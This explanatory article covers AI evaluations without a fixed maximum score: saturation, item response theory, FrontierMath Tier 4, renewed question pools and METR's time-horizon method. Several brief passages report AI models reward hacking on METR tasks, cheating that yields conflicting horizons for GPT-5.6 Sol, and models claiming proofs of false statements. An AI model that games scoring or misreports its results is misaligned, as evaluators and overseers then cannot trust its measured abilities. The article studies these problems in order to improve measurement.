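# AI evaluations with no fixed maximum score: how they are built, scored and compared

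## Why test scores reach a maximum and what removes it

An AI evaluation measures what an AI system can do. Most evaluations of language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, work like a written exam. Researchers compile a list of questions or tasks, record the right answer to each, run every model on the same list and report the share it solves. An unchanging list like this is called a fixed test set, and a published one that many groups use is called a benchmark. Fixed test sets are cheap to run and easy to understand, but they have a ceiling, which is the highest score any model can get, however capable it is. Once the best models come near the ceiling, their scores no longer show which of them is better.

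Models now reach the maximum score quickly. A new benchmark is less and less likely to last even a year, as the Heidelberg Laureate Forum's *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks* observes. Researchers have responded with other kinds of evaluation. Some replace the questions on a schedule. Others measure the length of the tasks a model can finish, how well it forecasts events, whether it can solve open problems, how much money it earns, or how it performs against other models.

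### How a ceiling hides a difference

The arithmetic comes from item response theory, a branch of statistics that grew up around school and aptitude tests. It gives each model an ability and each item a difficulty, places both on one scale, and supposes that

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty)))

On this logistic curve, a model whose ability equals an item's difficulty solves it half the time, and each further unit of ability multiplies the odds of success by about 2.7. Only the difference between ability and difficulty matters, so adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change any prediction. More generally, *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the ability scale has no natural origin or unit, and the analyst has to fix both by convention.

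The curve predicts that two models, one of ability 4 and one of ability 5, will score 98.2 and 99.3 percent on items of difficulty 0, and 38 and 62 percent on items of difficulty 4.5. The same one-unit difference in ability therefore produces a gap of about one percentage point on the easy items and 24 on the hard ones.

Sampling error makes the easy test even worse. The standard error of a score s on n items is roughly the square root of s(1 − s)/n. By that formula, if the two models' errors are independent, separating these models at the 95 percent level takes about 730 items of difficulty 0, or about 30 items of difficulty 4.5. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses the same formula but by default replaces n with its square root, to avoid implausibly small standard errors on benchmarks with hundreds of thousands of items. With that change, the easy items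 would be even less useful.

*Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) describes the two usual extensions of the simple curve. The first adds a number for how sharply each item separates strong models from weak ones, and the second adds a minimum chance of success to allow for lucky guesses. When *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) compared the three curves on language-model results, the extended curves predicted no better than the simple one, probably because there were too few models to fit the extra numbers.

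When percentages have bunched together on a test, estimating each model's ability cannot recover differences that the items did not bring out. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (2025) argues for ability estimates because percent correct treats every item alike, when success on a hard item should count differently from success on an easy one. Ability estimates do help when models take different items, or when some items discriminate better than others. But if the estimate assumes that items differ only in difficulty, models that all take the same items end up in exactly the order that percent correct gives.

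### Saturation and its two causes

An evaluation is saturated when the best models score so near its ceiling that it no longer separates them. Akhtar and colleagues call a benchmark saturated only if the top five models' scores are statistically indistinguishable and approach the highest score the benchmark has been observed to allow. They call it stagnated if the top models' scores are similar but low, since a better generation of models may spread the scores out again. Others use only a score threshold. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026), for example, counts a benchmark as saturated above 90 percent.

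Akhtar and colleagues examined 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 29 were saturated, with older ones saturated more often. They report that keeping the questions private made little difference, but only four of the 60 were private, so the evidence is weak. They also found that benchmarks curated by experts were less likely to be saturated. However, they acknowledge that a benchmark's age confounds their comparisons of how benchmarks were constructed.

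OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports scores for six models on both a saturated test and a fresh one. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, all six score between 92.6 and 96.0 percent. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks, they range from 19.1 to 57.9 percent. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash ranks second on GPQA Diamond and last on Terminal-Bench 4.0. The two tests measure different skills, so the curve above does not explain the whole contrast, but the six models would look nearly equal if judged by GPQA Diamond alone.

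A score ceiling can also spoil an experiment that isn't meant to rank models. *SimGuide* (2026) used three models to compare several ways for a software agent to store what it knows about a user's preferences. With the weakest model, Llama 3.3 70B, all five differences between methods were statistically significant. Three were significant with GPT-4o, and two with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The smallest differences lost significance on the strongest models. A ceiling would produce this pattern, but so would strong models having less need of a good storage method, and a test with scores this close to the maximum cannot distinguish the two explanations.

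*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) gives two reasons why models reach maximum scores: they have become more capable, and many test sets have probably entered their training data. The second problem is called contamination, and it occurs when an evaluation's items or answers are in a model's training data or in material it can look up during the test. Results on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a known software vulnerability into a working attack, suggest how large the effect could be. GPT-6 Astra scored 100 percent. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities that became known between June and August 2026, and Astra scored 39 percent on it. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, fell from 78.5 percent to 5.5 percent. The new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit, so these drops are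 only upper limits on the effect of contamination. Whatever the cause, Astra's perfect score overstated how well it could exploit new vulnerabilities.

Akhtar and colleagues point out that if a benchmark is a valid test of a task, saturation without contamination means that models can do the task.

### FrontierMath Tier 4: fourteen months from bottom to top

FrontierMath is a collection of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI, a non-profit research organisation. Its first three tiers date from November 2024. In July 2025 Epoch added Tier 4, which has 50 research-level problems. Professors and postdoctoral researchers wrote most of them. Each spent some weeks on a small research project, then turned the result into a question whose answer a program can check. Epoch wrote at the time that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades.

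When FrontierMath Tier 4 launched, the best score was about 5 percent, according to Sina's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a Chinese news report. Wolf's *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (2025) reports 6.3 percent for OpenAI's o4-mini, or three of the 48 problems that Epoch kept private and scored, and zero for most other leading models. With nearly every model at or near zero, the test separated them no better than a saturated test would. That autumn GPT-5 Pro solved six problems, or 13 percent, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*. A few months later GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

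After OpenAI found more errors in FrontierMath than expected, Epoch audited the whole collection, using two AI models to flag suspect problems and mathematicians to review them. It released a second version on 12 June 2026. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records that Epoch corrected 12 problems in Tier 4 and removed 7, which left 43, of which 41 are private. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that on the new set GPT-5.5 scored about 75 percent and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 88. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6 percent, or 40 of 41. LLM Reference, a website that copies Epoch's data files, lists the same score from a run that Epoch started on 30 August. Astra also solved the one problem that no model had solved before, and in September Epoch declared the tier saturated.

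Some of the rise must come from the repairs, since a faulty problem can reject a correct answer. Even if all 19 faulty problems had wrongly rejected correct answers from o4-mini at launch, its corrected score would be 22 out of 48 instead of 3, still less than half. It is harder to tell how much of the jump from 38 to 75 percent came from the repairs, because the first score predates them and the second does not. Contamination is also a reasonable suspicion, since OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has the problems and solutions for 28 of the original 48. But GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 percent of the problems OpenAI could see and 55 percent of those it could not, the reverse of what leakage would produce, and Epoch did not find the difference statistically significant. This comparison did not include Astra.

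A model's score on a fixed list of problems also depends on the harness (the software around the model that supplies its tools, memory, prompts and limits) and the budget (the money, time or tokens the model may use on one attempt). Tokens are the short pieces of text in which models read and write. Epoch's harness for FrontierMath lets a model run Python code and stops it at one million tokens. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* notes that Epoch raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025, because models kept reaching the old limit, and reran only a selection of recent strong models. Such choices can affect scores by more than the difference between two generations of models. Early in 2025 OpenAI reported that o3-mini solved over 32 percent of the problems in FrontierMath's first three tiers, while Epoch's own run gave 11 percent. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* examines this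 discrepancy. Epoch suggested that OpenAI may have used a stronger harness, more computing or a different subset of the problems.

Tier 4 has very little room left for higher scores. A model better than Astra can solve at most one more problem, which is worth 2.4 points.

### What each alternative gives up

A fixed test set has three convenient properties. Every model is tested on the same items, so scores from different dates are comparable, at least if the harness and budget don't change. The answers are known beforehand, so a program can grade the responses. The score is a fraction of a fixed total, so a reader can understand it without knowing how other models did. Every way to avoid the score ceiling gives up at least one of these properties.

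| Kind of evaluation | Same items each time | Answers known beforehand | Score is a share of a maximum | What can still run out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed test set | Yes | Yes | Yes | Items that the best models fail |
| Renewed items | No | Yes | Yes | Fresh items of sufficient difficulty |
| Task length | Yes, until someone adds tasks | Yes | No: hours of human work | Long tasks |
| Forecasts | No | No: events supply them later | No: an error, with 0 as the best value | Predictability of the events |
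| Unsolved problems | Yes, until solved | No: a program checks each solution | Usually, a count out of a list | Problems that are open but within reach |
| Outcomes with no maximum | Yes | There is no single right answer | No: money or goods | What the test environment allows |
| Ratings between models | Usually not | No: a judge or the rules of a game decide | No: a difference from rivals | Close rivals, and judges who can see the difference |

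The entry in the table most similar to Tier 4 is a set of unsolved problems. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, uses 68 conjectures that were open in August 2026 and gives every model the same budget of $300 per problem. The problems and budget are fixed, as in an exam, but there is no answer key. Astra scored 97.6 percent on Tier 4 and 3 percent on these conjectures.

Evaluators can also keep the same items but stop scoring them with an answer key. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) used items that it classed as saturated, though weaker models could still fail some of them. A judge compared the models' written work in pairs on items they had answered correctly, and these comparisons still helped to predict ability. The advantage shrank as the study raised the number of models that had to solve an item before it counted as saturated, so the information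 left in very easy items seems to be limited.

A more conservative response is to write a harder exam. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes the classic benchmarks as sets of tasks that are text-only, short, easy to grade, and within the reach of human experts but not of models, and recommends dropping at least one of these properties. The resulting benchmark may well last longer than GPQA did, but if it is still a list of tasks with a maximum score, it will eventually saturate too.

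### An unlimited scale is not an unlimited measurement

When people call an evaluation open-ended, they often conflate the claim that its scale has no maximum with the claim that it can still measure performance at the high end of that scale.

Ability in the logistic curve can be any number, but a test score has a maximum. Suppose a model answers all 100 items on a test correctly, and every item has difficulty 0. The higher the ability assumed for the model, the better the curve fits this result, so there is no finite best estimate. The result supports only a lower bound on ability of about 3.5, with 95 percent confidence. A model of ability 5 would get a perfect score about half the time and a model of ability 10 almost always, so a perfect score is not enough to tell them apart.

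A scale in hours has the same weakness. The best-known measure of task length, the time horizon from the research organisation METR, has no maximum value, since a task can always be longer. Yet Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* refers to METR's measurements "before it saturated". The measurement saturated because the tasks used for it ran out.

A test whose questions are replaced is still scored out of 100%, but it can keep distinguishing between the best models for as long as somebody supplies questions they get wrong. For someone who wants to know which of two strong models is better, this is more useful than a scale with no maximum.

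### Three questions for any method

The first question to ask about scores is whether they are comparable over time. A fixed list of problems does not guarantee that they are. On Tier 4, for example, the 5 percent and 97.6 percent scores come from different versions of the problems and different token budgets.

Tests cost money both to build and to run. Each Tier 4 problem took weeks of a mathematician's time, and the test was useful for fourteen months. Other designs instead spend more on a steady supply of new questions, long model runs, or human judges.

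A percentage score is hard to interpret because it depends on which problems were chosen for the test, and a correct answer earns the same point however the model reached it. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two Tier 4 problems by the mathematician Jay Pantone that models solved validly, but with numerical shortcuts he had not intended. When Astra solved the last unsolved problem in the tier, also one of his, Pantone said its method was close to his own.

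## Replacing the questions on a schedule

A renewed pool has known answers and is scored as a percentage, like a fixed test set, but its organisers keep adding new questions and retiring old ones. This way, models always face some questions that did not exist when developers gathered the training data.

Replacing the questions protects against contamination, but it prevents saturation only if the new items are also harder than the old ones, and most renewed pools have no way to ensure that. Dynabench, which Facebook's AI researchers launched in 2020, was an early exception. It asked people to write questions that the current model got wrong but other people could answer. Developers then trained a stronger model, and the writers tried to fool that one. The questions got harder as the models improved, but every round needed people to write and check them. Later pools mostly use material that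 people already produce for other reasons, which is much cheaper.

### Building and running a pool

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024), a test of programming ability, shows the basic procedure. The researchers took problems from the contests that LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces regularly hold. Their scripts download each problem, record the contest date, and exclude problems that contain images, have several correct answers, or exceed a difficulty limit. Each problem has about 17 tests. A model writes ten programs per problem, and its score is the share that pass every test. LeetCode hides its tests, so the researchers had GPT-4-Turbo write programs that generate test inputs.

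The date stamps let anyone compute a score for a chosen period. For a fair comparison, the period should begin after every model's training cutoff, the date its training data ends. If a developer does not publish the cutoff, the model's release date serves instead.

Public software projects supply longer tasks. When someone reports a fault, in what programmers call an issue, a developer often submits a fix and tests that fail without it. SWE-bench, a fixed test set from 2023, contains 2,294 such cases from 12 projects. The model receives the code from before the fix and has to make the failing tests pass without breaking the others. Each task needs a working installation of the project as it was at the time. People used to set these up by hand, which took more than 200 hours for one similar collection.

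Two groups have automated this work. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*, used a language-model agent that reads a project's installation instructions, installs the project and runs its tests. The agent can install only library versions that existed at the time of the issue. Their pool, SWE-bench-Live, started with 1,319 tasks. Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-rebench*, extracted 21,336 usable tasks from about 450,000 proposed fixes and chose 294 for their benchmark. They run every model themselves, five times, with the same harness and prompts, and flag any result that includes issues older than the model.

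MathArena uses problems from mathematics competitions, which the organisers have already checked for originality. It runs models between a few hours and a few days after a contest ends (Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues, *MathArena*, 2025). Each model answers every problem four times. A program compares the answers with the official ones, a language model double-checks, and people examine the cases where the two disagree. For contests that require proofs, two human judges grade each solution. MathArena has since added questions from new research papers. According to *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a language model writes a question from a recent paper and checks that it is well posed and does not follow from earlier work. A person then reviews it. Models answer these questions without web search so that they cannot look up the paper.

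LiveBench covers several subjects, including mathematics, coding and data analysis. In *LiveBench*, White, Dooley and colleagues (2024) planned to replace one sixth of the benchmark's 1,000 questions every month, choosing mainly the oldest and easiest tasks, and to keep the new questions private for a month. A revision of the paper with results for models from November 2024 still lists only two completed updates, so the schedule seems to have slipped early on.

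| Pool | Source of new items | Renewal | Who runs or funds it | Latest dated figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench | Programming contests | As contests take place | Researchers at Berkeley, MIT and Cornell | 511 problems (May 2024) |
| LiveBench | Contests, news, papers, datasets, generated puzzles | One sixth a month, as planned | Abacus.AI, an AI company, as sponsor | 58 models, 21 datasets (May 2026) |
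| SWE-bench-Live | Issues in software projects | Monthly, as planned | Microsoft | 1,319 tasks from 93 projects (April 2025) |
| SWE-rebench | Issues in software projects | Continuous | Nebius, a cloud-computing company | 294 tasks from 169 projects (May 2025) |
| MathArena | Mathematics contests, research papers | With each contest; monthly for papers | ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a Bulgarian institute, with public funds and Google computing | Average score of 84 percent (May 2026) |

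Replacing the questions costs little when someone else writes them. Balunovic and colleagues spent about $2,000 to run more than 50 models on 162 problems, while Humanity's Last Exam, a fixed test set, offered a $500,000 prize pool to attract questions. The recurring cost is rerunning the models. LiveBench keeps at most 50 models on its leaderboard, so 200 questions per model require up to 10,000 answers a month. Proofs cost far more. GPT-5's 24 answers to the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems cost $200 because the model wrote 32 proofs for each answer and then picked the best one.

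### Contamination by item date

Date stamps make it possible to compare a model's scores on items from before and after its training cutoff. In LiveCodeBench, the largest drop was for DeepSeek's 33-billion-parameter base model, which solved about 60 percent of the LeetCode problems from May 2023 and almost none from September 2023, the month DeepSeek released it. There were only about 18 LeetCode problems a month, so the near-zero score is partly bad luck. The model scored about 16 percent on all problems since September, including those from the other two sites LiveCodeBench uses. Mistral's Codestral model had a smaller drop, from 36.5 percent on problems up to January 2024 to 28.3 percent on later ones.

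LeetCode's problems might instead have become harder in the autumn of 2023. GPT-4-Turbo is a good check on this because its training data ended in April 2023, so every problem in the pool was new to it. Jain and colleagues found no comparable drop in its scores over the same months, so a sudden jump in difficulty is unlikely to have caused DeepSeek's sharp drop. Scores on AtCoder stayed fairly level for all models, so contest problems in general do not seem to have become harder. A modest rise in difficulty could still account for some of Codestral's eight-point drop.

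Human contestants' scores offer another way to control for difficulty. Balunovic and colleagues compared models' scores on the 2025 AIME, an American high-school contest, with their scores on the 2024 edition, which had been online for a year. They found the human percentile that matched each model's 2025 score, then used the human score at that percentile in 2024 to predict how well the model should have done that year. Many models did better on the 2024 contest than predicted, often by 10 to 20 percent, and one, QwQ-Preview-32B, by about 40 percent. The discrepancy was much smaller for HMMT, a less prominent contest that developers are less likely to have included in training data.

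Even a new contest can include problems that resemble existing ones. The researchers found similar versions of 8 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems online, but these were mostly easier problems and had little effect on the overall results.

The evidence from software projects is harder to interpret. With the same harness and settings, Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a hand-checked subset of 500 SWE-bench tasks, but 19.25 percent of SWE-bench-Live. Badertdinov and colleagues found a similar gap for DeepSeek-V3-0324, which scored 39.7 percent on SWE-bench Verified and 21.3 percent on tasks from March and April 2025. Both papers suggest that models may have overfitted to SWE-bench or seen its tasks in training.

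But hand-checking also removes tasks with unclear descriptions or faulty tests, and an automated pipeline lets more of them through. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to judge whether a task's tests were sound. It agreed with human reviewers 67 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for always giving the more common verdict. They acknowledge that faulty tasks may lower scores on their benchmark.

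The issue dates in SWE-bench-Live are also evidence against a simple contamination explanation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate was roughly level for issues from early 2024 to early 2025, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that newer issues are not harder. But the model came out in February 2025, so its training data could have included the fixes for the older issues, and it did no better on those. Having seen a project's history therefore seems to have helped little, unless a change in difficulty canceled the benefit. Most of the gap between 43 and 19 percent probably comes from the hand-checking, or from developers tuning their systems to SWE-bench.

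### Small windows, changing difficulty and ageing items

A short time window keeps contamination low, but it contains few items. A model that solves 5 of 15 hard problems scores 33 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 12 to 62 percent. That interval is too wide to tell a model that usually fails from one that succeeds half the time.

Repeated attempts at the same problems reduce uncertainty less than they seem to. GPT-5 scored 55 percent on 20 recent problems from Project Euler, an online collection of mathematics problems that require programming, and MathArena reported a margin of error of 10.9 points. That margin treats all 80 answers, four per problem, as independent. If the four attempts at a problem always succeeded or failed together, the margin would be about 22 points. The smaller margin is reasonable for measuring how reliably GPT-5 solves these 20 problems, but it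 is too small for predicting its score on the next 20. *Beyond Benchmarks* acknowledges that MathArena's proof contests, which have between 6 and 12 problems each, can track the field's progress but cannot reliably rank models.

The mix of easy and hard questions can also change between windows. On SWE-bench-Live, Claude solved 48 percent of the tasks whose official fix changed fewer than five lines in a single file, under 10 percent of those whose fix touched three or more files, and none of those whose fix touched seven or more. Suppose a month's tasks are of two kinds, easy ones that a model solves 48 percent of the time and hard ones that it solves 8 percent of the time. If the share of easy tasks falls from 30 to 20 percent, the model's score falls from 20 to 16 percent even though the model has not changed. Correcting for this requires linking, a statistical step that puts both windows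 on one scale.

The rankings before and after each of LiveBench's first two updates had a correlation above 0.997. This is weak evidence that rankings stay stable when questions are replaced, because the first update only added 90 questions and the second replaced 132 out of 1,000, so models were mostly answering the same questions as before. The share of questions that are new matters more than how often they change. OmniBench, a Chinese-language test built from everyday questions (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), is updated weekly, but only in a category that makes up 4 percent of its items.

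Each model release also shortens the window of usable items, because a clean comparison can include only items newer than the newest model in it. GPT-5 had the highest average in MathArena's 2025 comparison on four contests, but OpenAI released it in August 2025, months after those contests took place. MathArena's leaderboard flags such results. In SWE-rebench's first table, nine of the 13 entries were for models released after 1 March 2025, so the January tasks were already potentially contaminated for most entries. Questions about future events avoid this problem until the outcome is known.

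### Ranking models on different questions

As a pool changes, older and newer models have answered fewer of the same questions. MathArena stops running older models and uses item response theory to estimate their missing scores from other models' results. *ONEBench to Test Them All* (Ghosh, Dziadzio and colleagues, 2025) relies much more heavily on this kind of estimate. It merges existing test sets into one growing pool instead of replacing questions. Users select the items relevant to a capability and get a ranking of models on them.

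This means that test sets use different kinds of score, and that most models have results for only some of the items. Ghosh and colleagues therefore developed an algorithm to combine the available results, and its estimates approach the true scores as results accumulate. When all items used the same kind of score, its rankings closely matched those from simple averages. The rankings changed little even with more than 95 percent of the results missing, which could reduce the cost of evaluation by a factor of up to 20.

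In practice, results are rarely missing at random. Evaluators tend to run only new models on new tests, which may make rankings less stable. Merging also doesn't fix contamination in the old test sets, or saturation if most of the questions are easy.

### Renewed pools can still saturate

New items are only as hard as their source. LiveCodeBench takes its AtCoder problems from beginner contests and excludes any with a difficulty rating above 500, because the models of 2024 failed nearly all the harder problems, which made them difficult to compare. If the limit stays, a model that can solve everything below it will score near 100 percent on every future window.

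Balunovic and colleagues warned in 2025 that MathArena's contests with numerical answers might saturate as early as 2026. By May 2026, MathArena actively maintained only one part of its original benchmark, Project Euler. *Beyond Benchmarks* reports that average performance across the platform rose from 45 to 84 percent in a year, and that GPT-5.5 scored 98 percent on the 2026 USA Math Olympiad and 74 percent on research-level questions. The research-level questions may also saturate soon. LLM Reference lists Claude Opus 5 at 91.3 percent on MathArena's June 2026 set of 49 questions from recent papers, which is equivalent to missing about four.

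Organisers can deliberately select harder items. LiveBench retires its easiest tasks first, and average scores fell by about 1.2 percent over its first two updates. MathArena built a set called Apex from 12 problems in 2025 contests that none of the models it tried could solve. This is close to Dynabench's method, but uses existing problems instead of specially written ones. Selecting problems this way distorts comparisons. The models used for the selection start near zero because the set contains only problems they failed, so a later model can look like a bigger improvement than it is.

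MathArena has also added new kinds of task, and in May 2026 models had the most room to improve on these. One requires models to prove research-level results in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. Another gives models false statements based on recent papers, which they often claimed to have proved.

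## Measuring the length of task a model can complete

Even when a question pool is renewed, a model's score is still the share of questions it solves. METR, a non-profit, instead reports a time horizon, which is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50 percent. Task length is measured by how long a skilled person takes. If a model has a 50 percent horizon of two hours, METR predicts that it will succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon does not describe how long the model itself works. Models are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

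A task in this sense is one connected piece of work. METR would count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could do them in parallel.

### Timing people and running models

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps of programming work that take a person between one and 30 seconds, such as picking the shell script out of four files. Another 97 take between one minute and 30 hours. A typical 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data files, then write a program that does it. The other seven are machine-learning research problems that each take eight hours. A program scores every task.

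METR then times people on the tasks. It hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years of experience on average, and asked them to work as quickly as possible. They made more than 800 attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The time for a task is the geometric mean of its successful attempts, so one very slow person affects it less than they would an ordinary average. On the two collections with longer tasks, 272 of the 558 attempts failed, so their times are left out. Researchers estimated times for 21 tasks that had no measurements.

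Each model attempts every task several times, about eight in the original study and six in METR's current procedure, using a harness with token and time limits. Each attempt counts as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, METR sets the pass mark at human level, which for the eight-hour research problems is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Staff also check for reward hacking, in which the model exploits a flaw in the scoring. The process takes at least one to two weeks per model.

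### From success rates to hours

METR fits the logistic curve described in the first section, but uses human time as the difficulty of a task instead of estimating difficulty from the models' results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the model's 50 percent horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR chooses the h and β that make the model's passes and failures most likely. The tasks belong to about 80 families of similar tasks, and METR gives less weight to each task in a larger family. A family of 20 tasks counts about 4.5 times as much as a family of one.

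Suppose a model has a 50 percent horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, meaning that each doubling of task length lowers the natural logarithm of the odds of success by 0.6. An 80 percent success rate means odds of four to one, and the natural logarithm of 4 is about 1.39. Dividing by 0.6 gives 2.3, so the model reaches 80 percent on tasks 2.3 doublings shorter than 4 hours, which is about a fifth as long, or 48 minutes. The same curve predicts 77 percent success on one-hour tasks and 23 percent on 16-hour tasks.

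The 80 percent horizon depends heavily on the slope. With a slope of 1 per doubling and the same 50 percent horizon of 4 hours, it would be 92 minutes. Two models with equal 50 percent horizons can therefore differ a lot in how reliably they complete shorter tasks.

A model can succeed consistently on some tasks near its 50 percent horizon and fail consistently on others. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

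To estimate uncertainty, METR repeatedly draws random samples of task families, tasks and attempts, refits the curve to each sample, and reports an interval that covers 95 percent of the resulting horizons. It estimates the trend by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date. Kwa and colleagues trust this line more than any single model's horizon because all models take the same tasks. If the hour-long tasks in the suite happen to be easy for AI, every model's horizon comes out too high, but the growth between models changes little.

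### The trend and its revisions

Kwa and colleagues found that the 50 percent horizon rose from 2 seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3 in 2025. It doubled every 207 days, with a 95 percent interval from 166 to 240 days. The 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate, every 204 days.

In January 2026 METR moved to a larger suite, Time Horizon 1.1, adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, for a total of 228. The removed and revised tasks generally had confusing descriptions, faulty scoring or easy opportunities for reward hacking. The number of tasks that take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also replaced its own testing software with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. This change had a fairly small effect on the results.

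All the figures in this table predate a correction that METR made in March 2026.

| | Original suite | Suite 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, first version | 5.4 minutes | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes (68 to 281) | 214 minutes (117 to 480) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes (110 to 1,268) | 320 minutes (170 to 729) |
| Doubling time since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days, with old values for models before 2023 |
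| Doubling time since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Doubling time since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The new suite lowered the horizons of old models and raised those of new ones, so recent growth looked faster. METR thinks the added tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty, and that the two suites therefore measure slightly different things. The effect on forecasts is large, because a horizon that doubles every 196 days grows 3.6-fold in a year, while one that doubles every 89 days grows 17-fold. When Kwa and colleagues extended their trend, it reached a horizon of one working month (167 hours) between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

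The March correction concerned a penalty on steep slopes in METR's curve-fitting code, which had made every curve slightly too shallow. For a strong model, most tasks in the suite are shorter than its horizon, so the data mainly fix the curve at short task lengths, where success is high. A shallower curve then reaches 50 percent at a longer task length. Suppose a model succeeds on 80 percent of two-hour tasks. With a slope of 0.6 per doubling, its 50 percent horizon is about 10 hours, and with a slope of 0.55 it is about 11.5 hours. For a weak model, most tasks are longer than its horizon, and the same mistake made the horizon too short.

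METR reports that the fix lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 20 percent and affected earlier models less. Because the mistake had exaggerated the gap between old and new models, the doubling times in the table are probably slightly too short. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives rounded, corrected values of 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026.

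In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, METR researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) writes that in January she guessed the longest time horizon would be about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours within weeks, though she does not take that figure literally because the task suite has few very long tasks.

### Running out of long tasks

To estimate precisely the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks both shorter and longer than that. Its suite contains no task longer than 30 hours, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones, leaving too few to show where the model's success rate falls below half. The 95 percent interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5.3 to 66 hours. Lee concludes that nobody can tell whether the apparent acceleration in early 2026 was real or a statistical artefact.

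Where there is little data, the assumed shape of the curve largely determines the result. A logistic curve treats failure on a trivial task as nearly impossible, so a few such failures make the fitted slope shallower, which lengthens the estimated 50 percent horizon. When METR changed the data so that Opus 4.6 succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes, its 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though its record had improved. Its 80 percent horizon almost doubled, to more than 2 hours. Other reasonable curves lowered recent models' 50 percent horizons by up to 35 percent. The curve that best predicted results on unseen tasks uses the same slope for every model, whereas METR estimates a separate slope for each.

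A few individual tasks can also change a model's horizon a lot. About 15 percent of the suite is public, and without those tasks Opus 4.6's horizon drops from about 12 hours to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the difference comes from four of the machine-learning research problems, where Opus 4.5 had succeeded in 0 to 50 percent of attempts and Opus 4.6 succeeded in 86 to 100 percent. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR suspects that the model is simply good at problems of this kind. *How to game the METR plot* had already pointed out that a developer could raise a model's horizon considerably by doing well on the few longest tasks, whether by luck or by overfitting.

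On 8 May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. The interval for Mythos Preview ran from 8.5 to 55 hours. *The Customer Is the Builder* (2026), which fits its own trend to METR's data, follows METR's rule of leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours, so its trend does not cover the strongest models.

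Reward hacking adds to the problem. When a model cheats on an attempt, the evaluator can count the attempt as a failure, count it as a success, or leave it out. In June 2026, METR obtained three incompatible horizons for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depending on how it counted cheating. The choice matters little if a model rarely cheats or still fails many tasks. But if it completes nearly every task in the suite, a few disputed attempts on the longest ones can determine the estimate.

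### Whether human time measures difficulty

Most criticism of the method concerns its unit, the time a human expert needs to complete a task. In *The latest AI scaling graph*, Gary Marcus praised the care that went into METR's tasks but disputed that this time is a good measure of difficulty for a machine. Models struggle with some tasks that people do quickly, such as simple spatial reasoning, and easily complete some that would take people extremely long.

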